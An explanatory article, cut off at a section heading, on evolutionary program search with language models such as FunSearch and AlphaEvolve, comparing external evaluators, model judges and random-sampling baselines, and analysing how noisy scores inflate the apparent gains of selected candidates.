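# Evolutionary Search with Language Models: External Evaluators and the Model's Own Judgment as Fitness Signals

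## How evolutionary search with language models works

Evolutionary search solves problems by repeated variation and selection. A computer keeps a pool of attempted solutions, scores each one, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies, and repeats the process. When the solutions are programs, researchers call the method genetic programming, and for most of its history the alterations were random edits to the code. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used large language models, trained on text and code, to make the alterations.

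The outcome depends heavily on the score, because the score determines which attempts survive. The best-known systems compute it by running a program and measuring something, such as its running time or the size of an object it produces. This limits the method to problems where there is something to measure. A language model can also judge how good an attempt is, and it can do this as readily for an essay or a research plan as for a sorting routine. It is harder to say whether that judgment can serve as the score.

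### One turn of the loop

A person starts the search by supplying a program that does a task badly and a procedure for scoring programs that attempt the task. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system introduced by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), the first program can consist of one-line functions that return constants, as long as it runs.

One example starts with a program that trains an image classifier. The system picks a program from its store and builds a prompt around it. The prompt tells the language model to act as an expert software developer, shows an earlier program with its results (79.6% of images classified correctly) and the current program (86.2%), and asks for a new idea. The model replies that the network is rather small and proposes six blocks of layers instead of three, along with an optimiser that penalises large weights. It writes the changes as edits, each giving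 a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits and passes the new program to the scoring procedure, which runs it and returns one or more scores. The system stores the program with its scores, then picks another program to improve.

A *candidate* is a program, prompt or text that the search has produced and may keep. The *fitness signal* is the score or ranking that determines which candidates survive and become *parents*, the starting points for new candidates.

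*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, chooses parent programs and builds a prompt from them. Higher-scoring programs and shorter programs have a better chance of selection. The system draws two, puts the worse one first, and labels them version 0 and version 1. It ends the prompt with only the header of version 2, which the model then completes. Two earlier programs worked better than one, and more than two added little. The system discards the new program if it crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or produces invalid output.

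The language model does not change during the search. FunSearch drew roughly a million programs from a frozen model called Codey. The search's progress is held in the store of programs and reaches the model only through the prompt. A scoring error therefore affects later steps, because an overrated program appears in later prompts as an example to build on.

### Why a language model makes the changes

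Random edits work fairly well when small changes have small effects. Slightly changing a weight in a neural network, for example, usually leaves its behavior almost the same. Random edits work less well on code, because a single wrong character can stop a program from running, and many improvements require several changes that only make sense together. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Evolution through Large Models*. They planted up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The first four bugs each misnamed a variable, and the fifth changed the two to a three. Each method had a single step to fix all the bugs.

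Random mutation succeeded exponentially less often as the number of bugs increased, and produced no correct program in 100,000 trials when all five were present. If a random edit had, for example, a one in twenty chance of fixing any given bug, and the fixes were independent, it would fix all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. The language model repaired all five bugs, and its success rate dropped noticeably only at the fifth, which was a different kind of mistake from the others. The model was small by current standards, with 300 million parameters, and had learned from code changes on GitHub and the messages describing them.

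The test may overstate the model's ability, since the function comes from a standard benchmark and consistent renaming is a routine programming task. The main experiment in the same paper partly addresses this concern. Lehman and colleagues used Sodarace, a simulated world of two-dimensional walking robots that the model had not seen in training. Starting from a mediocre hand-written design, the search generated hundreds of thousands of programs that produced working walkers.

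Calling a language model takes far more computation than a step of ordinary local search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches on a graph problem, where local search adds or removes one edge at a time and keeps any change that helps. They argue that using a model can still be worthwhile, because a search over programs that generate graphs may need to examine thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. Many of the best mathematical objects can be described by short programs, unlike many of the messy near-misses that trap a local search. They plausibly suggest that the method might succeed because searching over programs steers it towards simple structures.

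### Islands and archives

A search that always generates new candidates from its current best one soon fills up with near-copies of it. If every small change to that candidate makes the score worse, the search stalls. To avoid this, a system has to keep some weaker candidates, and there are two common ways to choose them.

The system can split the population into *islands*, which are groups that evolve separately. In FunSearch, each prompt draws its programs from only one island, so a mediocre line of programs has time to improve before it competes with better ones. At intervals, the system compares the best program on each island and empties the worse half of the islands. It restarts each emptied island with a copy of a top program from one of the surviving islands, so good ideas spread slowly across the population.

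MAP-Elites instead sorts candidates into a grid by their traits. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and complexity as examples of these traits. Each cell holds the best-scoring candidate with a particular combination of traits. A new candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell, so a short, simple program can survive even if a long, complex one scores higher. Lehman and colleagues used MAP-Elites for their walkers, and AlphaEvolve's store combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands.

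Variety can also come from the scoring and the choice of models. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring candidates on several measures often improved the result even when they cared about only one, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples. Georgiev and colleagues observed that runs using only expensive models did worse than runs that sometimes called a cheap one, whose ideas were generally poorer but different from those of the expensive models.

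Even with these devices, the search depends just as much on the score. Within an island or a cell, it still tends to favor the higher-scoring candidate, so if the scores are wrong, the archive fills with the wrong candidates.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Lehman and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, had shown that a language model could replace the mutation step. FunSearch turned the idea on open mathematical problems. Its paper appeared online in December 2023 and in *Nature*'s print volume in January 2024. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025, and Novikov and colleagues list what they changed:

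| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Programs drawn from the model | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small ones; larger ones did not help | the strongest available do help |
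| Prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, their results, instructions, background reading |
| Measures optimised | one | several at once |

If a stronger model with a fuller prompt makes better proposals, the search needs fewer of them and can test each one more thoroughly. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. At that rate, FunSearch's million samples would have taken about 100 million hours.

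AlphaEvolve also gives the user more choice in what the evolving program does. In FunSearch the program builds the solution directly. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the evolving program searches for a solution. It receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds in that time. One slow call to the language model can then start millions of fast trials. Programs that do well early in a run tend to search broadly, and those that do well later tend to make fine adjustments. The winning programs are harder to read, although the final object is as easy to inspect as any other.

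Others have since built open versions. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve, a reimplementation of the approach, in 2025, and the Tokyo company Sakana AI built ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, built around islands, which beat both on six of nine problems under matched settings and budgets. It also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine, but AlphaEvolve was not rerun under matched conditions.

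*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced in December 2025 that Google was offering AlphaEvolve to outside customers for the first time, as a private preview. Google released it to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026, as announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). Customers must provide a starting program and a deterministic script that tests and scores the candidates Google's service generates. They can run the script on their own machines.

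### Where the verdict comes from

A script of that kind is an *external evaluator*, a procedure whose result comes from computation, measurement or proof rather than a language model's opinion. External evaluators can be test suites, simulations, timed runs or proof checkers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, limited its scope to problems whose solutions people can write as an algorithm and verify automatically.

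The evaluator makes an unreliable generator usable. Language models sometimes produce confident nonsense, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the evaluator as FunSearch's guard against it. Bad programs score badly and are dropped, which wastes some computing but means nobody has to read a million programs to find the good ones.

However, someone has to write the evaluator, and accounts differ on how much work that takes. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months uncovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the rewards until the search produced valid solutions. This may be because a mathematician looking for a larger set already knows what counts as better, whereas an engineer often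 has to work that out during the search.

A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares candidates. When the same model also writes the candidates, this is called *self-judgment*. AlphaEvolve lets users add a model judge, run as a separate call, to grade a quality such as simplicity, but the main score still comes from running the code.

*Held-out evaluation* means testing a candidate on cases that the search never used for selection. Suppose a search evolves a rule for packing items into bins and picks the winner by its results on one collection of items. That rule may have won partly because of quirks in the collection, and only testing it on a fresh collection can reveal this. Either an external evaluator or a model judge can score held-out cases, but fresh cases do not correct a judge that is wrong in the same way about all of them.

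### A score that needs no opinion

The cap set problem gives a simple example of an external evaluator. It concerns points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, so in two dimensions there are nine points. Three points add up to zero modulo 3 if their sum in every coordinate is divisible by 3. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three different points do this, and the task is to find the largest one.

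Suppose that one candidate program outputs the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). There are four ways to choose three of them, and the evaluator adds up each:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

No sum is (0,0), so the set is valid and scores 4. A second candidate outputs the same four points plus (2,2). Now (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3, so the set is invalid, and the system discards the program even if its code comments sound sensible. No other fifth point would have worked, because each of the five remaining points sums to (0,0) modulo 3 with some pair of the original four.

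FunSearch evolves a small function that gives each point a priority, rather than evolving the list of points itself. A fixed routine then repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not break the rule. The search starts from a function that gives every point the same priority. In two dimensions, if ties go to whichever point comes first in the list, the routine takes (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), takes (1,0) and (1,1), and skips the rest. The starting function therefore already finds a set of four points, which is the largest possible in two dimensions.

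In eight dimensions, the same starting function collects only the 256 points, out of 6,561, that are made up of 0s and 1s. Mathematicians had reached 496 by combining smaller cap sets in elaborate ways, and FunSearch evolved a priority function that yields 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, so nobody could have found the set by trying them all. But a computer can easily check the set by going through the 130,816 pairs among the 512 points, working out the one point that would bring each pair's sum to zero, and confirming that this point is not in the set.

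The check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but it does not show whether a larger one does (mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions). It is still close to ideal for guiding a search, because it gives the same answer every time, it always ranks a valid set of 512 above one of 496, and no argument can change its result.

If the search has no external evaluator, the language model that wrote two priority functions must also judge which is better. Its judgment may be right, but the search will rely on such judgments thousands of times, and each winner becomes an example for the next round. This raises the question of what conditions would have to hold for the model's judgment to replace the evaluator.

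## What external evaluators measure, and how much of the result they explain

An external evaluator can be a proof checker, which verifies a claim for every case, or a stopwatch, which times one run on one machine. A model judge would therefore have more or less to replace, depending on the kind of evaluator it stands in for.

### Exact checks and proofs

Google DeepMind used an exact check for AlphaEvolve's headline result, a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers). The standard method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 scheme, applied repeatedly, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a scheme of the same kind for complex-valued matrices that takes 48. The evolved programs search for the scheme's coefficients numerically, which can give 0.4998 instead of 0.5, so the evaluator rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole or half number. If the rounded scheme is exact,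 it works for every pair of these matrices. As with the cap sets, the check does not show that 48 is the minimum.

A claim about infinitely many objects needs a proof. Georgiev and colleagues searched for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in grids whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p and then wrap around. The search scored each program by the average size of its sets over many large primes, but these scores don't prove anything about other primes. For the promising programs, they asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to derive a formula for the size and prove it. One of the three-dimensional constructions needs at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is at most 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid.

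In one case, another Google system, AlphaProof, rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four and five dimensions, the mathematicians had to check the proofs by hand. Even with a Lean proof, a person still has to read the formal statement to check that it is the intended one. The proof also came after the search, during which the fitness signal was only a set of trials on particular primes.

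### Scores from a sample of cases

Most evaluators run only such trials. A test suite runs a candidate on a list of cases and counts or grades the results. A high score shows that the candidate handles those cases, though it may do worse on others. The programming contest site AtCoder grades entries on public tests during a contest and on private ones for the final ranking. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) took programs that had evolved on the public tests and rescored them on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's program lost 1,610, although it had also improved on the public tests.

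A simulator tests programs on cases drawn from a model of the world. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) uses a task called Cloudcast, in which programs plan how to broadcast data across a network and a simulator calculates the cost of the transfer. This allows thousands of bad plans to be tested without anyone paying for the transfers. But a plan that is cheap in the simulator is cheap in reality only if the simulator models the prices and the network correctly, and this simulator had a loophole that allowed a plan to contain a false price for itself.

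Timed runs avoid that problem because they use the real machine. Google DeepMind had AlphaEvolve shorten the running time of attention, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to one another. A fast program is useless if its output is wrong, so a timed run also needs a correctness test. In the encryption work described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, only correct programs with top scores return to the store. A fast time doesn't show how the program would perform on another chip or with inputs of another size, or whether it is correct on inputs nobody tried.

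A benchmark score is the weakest of these guarantees, because people usually care about a general ability and a benchmark tests it on only a few questions. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studies searches that design a *scaffold*, a fixed sequence of calls to a language model, and score it by how many problems it solves from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the accuracy of every scaffold found by search fell by more than 10%. Accuracy fell by only about 5% for the simpler method of asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, so harder questions probably explain only part of the drop. Small test sets and chance account for much of the rest.

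### Building an evaluator

Suppose a company wants a program that assigns parcels to delivery vans so that the vans drive as little as possible. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates. The first checks the code for syntax errors and security violations without running its main logic. The second runs the program in isolation on test cases and checks that it assigns every parcel and overloads no van. The third measures the distance driven, but only for programs that pass the first two.

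If a program fails at the first gate, the evaluator stops there and returns a large fixed penalty, such as minus one trillion. Otherwise it combines the results into a single number, which AlphaEvolve tries to raise, and also reports the separate scores and penalties behind that number. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* tells customers not to let a language model calculate this number. In one of the two guides, error logs go into later prompts so that the model can learn from its mistakes, while in the other, people study the logs of invalid programs afterwards.

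The order of the gates saves computing. If a full test takes 100 hours of computing and a one-hour test first removes nine candidates in ten, testing 1,000 candidates takes 11,000 hours instead of 100,000. AlphaEvolve can apply the same idea to the performance tests, using cases of increasing difficulty with a threshold to pass at each stage. But a program that would have done well on the hard cases may fail an easy one early and never reach them.

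### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail score can't guide the search until a program passes. Suppose again that a random edit has a one in twenty chance of fixing any given one of the five bugs planted in Lehman and colleagues' experiment. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a program with one bug left scores the same as a program with all five, so the search can't favor it and needs a single edit that fixes everything, which takes about 3.2 million attempts. If each repair makes one more test pass, the search can keep each repair and build on it. Each repair then takes about twenty attempts, so all five take about a hundred. A language model can fix several bugs at once and so depends less on partial credit, but it will still need several steps on a hard enough problem.

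Google Cloud recommends that a program passing four tests out of five get a score of 0.8 rather than an empty result, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs without a score. It also recommends graded penalties for breaking rules that a finished solution must obey. A plan that overloads a van by one parcel should get a smaller penalty than a plan that overloads it by fifty, so that the score reflects which plan is closer to a legal one.

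The size of the penalty matters too. If leaving a parcel at the depot lowers the score less than driving it to the customer, the search will leave parcels at the depot. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports a conversation about this problem between a mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team. The mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (flat sheets in higher dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve quickly reached a number that was easy to achieve, then tried new ideas without any sign of whether it was getting closer to a better one. Giving credit for cutting most of the edges could provide that sign, but the mathematician warned that an arrangement that cuts 99% of the edges may look quite unlike one that cuts them all. The team member suggested setting a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete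 arrangements but complete ones would still score higher.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

In a study published in November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several, and fell short on others. Google DeepMind had earlier reported similar proportions for more than 50 problems, with about 75% matched and 20% improved. Many of the known results are probably already optimal, so a match may be the best possible outcome.

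Georgiev and colleagues regard the choice of evaluator as critical. Sometimes the search settled on stable, trivial solutions until they designed a score that steered it away. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching cylinders and rejecting illegal arrangements outright, because it improves with small moves in the right direction, even before any two cylinders touch. The search also found loopholes, for example when the evaluator checked a condition only at scattered points, although it had to hold everywhere.

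Besides the evaluator, people also supplied knowledge of the problem. In one experiment, researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, in which every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. At first it found sets only slightly smaller than the full grid. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that smaller sets were possible, and how small, it immediately found better constructions and eventually reached that size. Nothing else in the experiment had changed, so the improvement came from that sentence. Users who knew the subject also did much better than those who did not.

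They conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that mathematicians could already have found by spending enough time combining standard ideas. They do not expect it to help with problems that need a deep new insight.

### Finding the right objective

Experts at Google DeepMind learned how to pose problems to AlphaEvolve by adjusting objectives over many months. In their work on kissing numbers, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, search mode worked better than asking for the arrangement directly, and the arrangement and the search method improved together. The team built this knowledge into an assistant that drafts the evaluator from a plain-language description.

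*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, published in May 2026, then followed eleven university mathematicians who used the assistant for three months. They set up more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, and rarely ran only one for a given problem. One participant's records show a series of short runs, each with a changed setup, before runs that lasted several days. Some changes closed loopholes, while others were made because users realized from watching AlphaEvolve that they had not quite known what they wanted.

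Google DeepMind staff built the tool and ran the study without a comparison group, so the study cannot show how much the assistant helped. It is better evidence of what people spend their effort on. Several of the mathematicians published papers on their results, which depend partly on objectives that a person had revised many times.

### Testing evolution against random sampling

If people supply the objective and much of the advice, it is unclear how much evolution adds. Google DeepMind tested this by removing parts of AlphaEvolve on two problems, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Removing evolution made the results worse, as did removing the strong model, the ability to edit a whole file, or the background material in the prompt. The developers chose both problems themselves, so the test is a narrow basis for a general claim.

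The simplest alternative to evolutionary search is random sampling, which gives a model the same prompt many times, scores all the programs it writes, and keeps the best. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, tested this on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Random sampling matched AlphaEvolve on two and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In the fuller 2026 study, Gideoni and colleagues report that it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on only four of the nine. They also added *sequential sampling*, which shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

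The table gives five of the nine problems. The last three columns come from runs that cost $20 each and used Gemini 2.5 models. AlphaEvolve's figures are its published results, which probably took a larger budget and more expert knowledge.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
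| Ratio of largest to smallest distance between points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Circles packed in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. This is surprising because sequential sampling uses the score only to choose the winner at the end. On these problems, picking high-scoring parents seems to have added little. The counts are uncertain because ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem.

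Reformulating the uncertainty inequality problem improved the bound more than changing the search method did. AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then rewrote the evaluator so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the new evaluator and the same budget, random sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

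Gains from the wording of the prompt can also be mistaken for gains from a better search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It reached its published result in all three runs with those hints, but in one of three with a plain prompt. If a comparison gives only one system the hints, it mostly measures their effect. *CodeEvolve* found differences between evolutionary systems under matched settings, so the design of the search has some effect, but that comparison does not show how well random sampling would have done.

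Outside mathematics, the results are mixed. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten AtCoder problems. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, random sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, on only two, while sequential sampling did so on six. Seeing earlier attempts seems to matter more in these competitions.

### Counting tokens

Comparisons usually give each method the same number of candidates, but Oved and colleagues argue that each should get the same number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new candidate uses between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while a fresh sample uses 4,000 to 6,000 because its prompt contains only the task description. With equal numbers of candidates, evolution therefore gets about six times as much computing.

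One study compared 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all using GPT-5-mini, with a pool of 8,000 independent samples per task. With equal token use, evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of system and task and fell slightly behind on one. It led by 23% to 28% on the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible.

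The researchers attribute much of evolution's apparent advantage to how the search budget was counted, but their figures only partly support this. Averaged over the 15 pairs, evolution led sampling by 9% at equal numbers of candidates and by 7% at equal tokens. Excluding invalid programs made a much larger difference. In a task of scheduling 300 transactions, one system seemed to beat sampling by a factor of five with a program that scheduled only three of them. Its lead fell to 2% when the researchers counted only complete schedules.

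The choice of model also mattered more. On the three tasks drawn from computer systems, evolution led by at most 5% with GPT-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it led by 30% on average, and by more than 50% on Cloudcast. Oved and colleagues concede that neither model's results settle how much the search helps.

### What changes during a run

A final score cannot show whether a search has found a new algorithm or adjusted some numbers in an old one. Pelleriti and colleagues examined the programs from 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on mathematical and AtCoder problems. Each run had 100 steps, but the best program was typically six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four on AtCoder. Most steps went into dead-end branches. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same branch.

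The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits to the program's overall design or efficiency were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Adding an outside library appeared the most useful, but the evidence for this is weak because a language model classified the edits, and this was the only category on which it did not agree well with human annotators.

They then tested how much of the gain in mathematics came from adjusting numerical constants. They took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their constants, using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. Each program got only 24 evaluations. For 13 of 15 programs, tuning matched or beat the best score from the whole run. In one Heilbronn run, evolution finished at 0.521, while a tuned program from the same run scored 0.886.

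The language model still contributed the structure that the tuning started from. But in the later part of many runs, the search seems to have made improvements that ordinary optimisation can make faster with the same evaluator. The breakthroughs were also partly repeatable. When the researchers repeated the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, the model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the original score.

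### Would harder problems separate the methods?

Defenders of evolutionary search can reply that these problems are too easy. If every method reaches the same ceiling, the comparison can't show how the methods would differ on problems where the ceiling is far away. Results from Oved and colleagues partly support this reply. Their comparison stopped when the pool of samples ran out. By then, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving, so evolution's lead would probably have grown with a larger budget.

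Something other than evolution must explain a good part of AlphaEvolve's lead on the kissing number in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593 and random sampling reached 438, but ShinkaEvolve, which also evolves its programs, reached only 402. AlphaEvolve's budget and expert guidance are the obvious candidates.

The Heilbronn problem is better evidence because two independent studies found that random sampling does worse on it. Good solutions seem to need a long series of improvements, which a model cannot make if it starts afresh each time. Yet sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve's result on this problem without choosing parents by score. The benefit may come mostly from showing the model earlier programs, and selecting the best ones may add less than is usually assumed.

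Gideoni and colleagues doubt that spending more money would change the result. They point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, with hundreds of dollars spent on each experiment. But that pipeline also evolved code, so its success casts doubt on the need for elaborate machinery without showing that the simple loop of revising earlier programs is unnecessary. None of these studies includes a fair comparison with random sampling on problems that need thousands of hours of computing.

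### Which tasks have an evaluator

Random sampling depends on the evaluator as much as evolution does. Oved and colleagues could draw 8,000 programs for a task and keep the best because a computer scored them all. In several of these experiments, random sampling did almost as well as evolution, but without the evaluator there would have been no way to choose among thousands of programs.

Google DeepMind focused AlphaEvolve on mathematics, computer science and the optimisation of computer systems because results in these fields can usually be computed or measured. It left tasks that need manual experiments outside the system's scope. A new material's strength may be objective, but the search cannot score thousands of candidates if a technician has to make and break each sample. A robotic laboratory or a trustworthy simulator could make such a task feasible.

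Other tasks have no measurement of quality. A program can count the words in an essay and check that its references exist, but it has no procedure for measuring how good the argument is. The same is true of an untested research plan or scientific hypothesis. Many practical tasks fall in between. For a customer service reply, a program can check the refund amount but not whether the tone suits an angry customer.

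## Random error in the score

The cap set check gives the same score every time, but many external evaluators are less exact. A timed run depends partly on what else the machine is doing, and a test suite's result depends on which cases it includes. *Selection noise* is this kind of random error in the scores a search uses to choose candidates. Repeating timings or adding test cases reduces it, but rerunning a program on the same 16 cases does not help if those cases happen to suit it.

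### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose two programs are equally good, and the evaluator independently scores each one either 5 points too high or 5 points too low, with equal chances. The search keeps the program with the higher score. That score is 5 points too high unless both scores were too low, which happens one time in four. The winner's score is therefore 2.5 points too high on average, even though the evaluator's errors average zero for each program.

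Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is weaker when the true differences between candidates are large compared with the errors. If one program is 30 points better than the other and the errors are much smaller than that, the better program wins regardless of the errors, and its score is right on average.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a search that keeps one current program, the *incumbent*, and tries to replace it. In each generation a language model writes K candidates, and the evaluator scores them all on n test cases. The model uses these quantities:

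- s is the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true quality.
- e is the spread of the random errors in their scores.
- σ is the spread of the scores themselves, so σ² = s² + e².
- h² = s²/σ² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences.
- κ is the average height of the best of K random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations above the mean. It is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

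On average, the winner's score is σκ above the candidates' mean score. A share h² of this lead is real, so the winner's expected true advantage over the average candidate is h²σκ, and the remaining (1 − h²)σκ is the expected overstatement. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

The formula assumes normal distributions and fresh test cases. The search compares every candidate with the same incumbent on the same cases, so the candidates' scores also share an error. If the incumbent scored low by chance on those cases, every candidate looks better by the same amount. This shared error does not change which candidate wins, and it averages to zero on fresh cases.

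### A worked example

For example, four candidates might have true accuracies with a spread of 2 points. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the noise variance is about 0.05 per case when any two candidates get different results on a tenth of the cases. With 16 cases, the variance of a candidate's average is 0.05/16, or about 0.0031. Its square root is 0.056, so e is 5.6 points.

| | 16 cases | 256 cases |
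|---|---|---|
| Spread of the errors, e | 5.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Spread of the scores, σ | 5.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Share of the variance that is real, h² | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Winner's apparent lead over the average candidate | 6.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Winner's real lead | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Expected overstatement | 5.4 points | 0.8 points |

With 16 cases, nearly all of the winner's lead comes from random error. A perfect evaluator would select a candidate 2.1 points better than the average, and using 256 cases achieves about four fifths of that improvement. This takes sixteen times as many evaluations but only cuts the error to a quarter, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

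With 16 cases, increasing the number of candidates to 16 raises the winner's real lead from 0.7 to 1.2 points, but it also raises the overstatement from 5.4 to 9.3 points.

The example so far only ranks the candidates, but a search usually adopts the winner only if it also scores higher than the incumbent. This condition increases the overstatement of the winner's gain when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a single rewrite is truly 5.6 points worse than the incumbent, and the error in its measured gain also has a spread of 5.6 points. The rewrite will score higher than the incumbent about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is 8.5 points too high on average, so a real loss of 5.6 points appears as a gain of about 3.

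### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model was given the current instruction and four mistakes made with it, then wrote four new versions. Under *greedy acceptance*, the search adopts the best-scoring new version whenever it scores higher than the current one. The instructions' true quality was estimated on 600 held-out items, to within about 2 points.

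First-generation rewrites often improved on the starting sentence, and on TREC at least three quarters of them did. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the instructions made little difference.

To check the formula, Hu and Tang picked winners on a small random subset of the held-out items and measured them again on the rest. With 16 items, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead. Across all the subset sizes they tried, the formula's h² differed from the observed share by about 6 percentage points on average. The formula overestimated the share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because such extreme scores are very unlikely under a normal distribution.

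They then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance and eight runs per condition. With 16 selection items, reused in every generation, the final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. On Banking77 with 16 items, the search's scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy did not improve.

More selection items also led to better instructions on TREC. The held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, adding selection items made no clear difference, and no condition gained more than 3.1 points. This may be because more accurate scores can only help if the model has proposed a better instruction to select.

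Starting from a one-sentence instruction leaves plenty of room for real progress, which can hide the effect of random error in the score. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction for TREC, searches with 16 items showed an average gain of 14.8 points on those items, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, the gain was 6.0 points on the search items and 4.6 points on held-out items.

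### The same error in prompt optimisers

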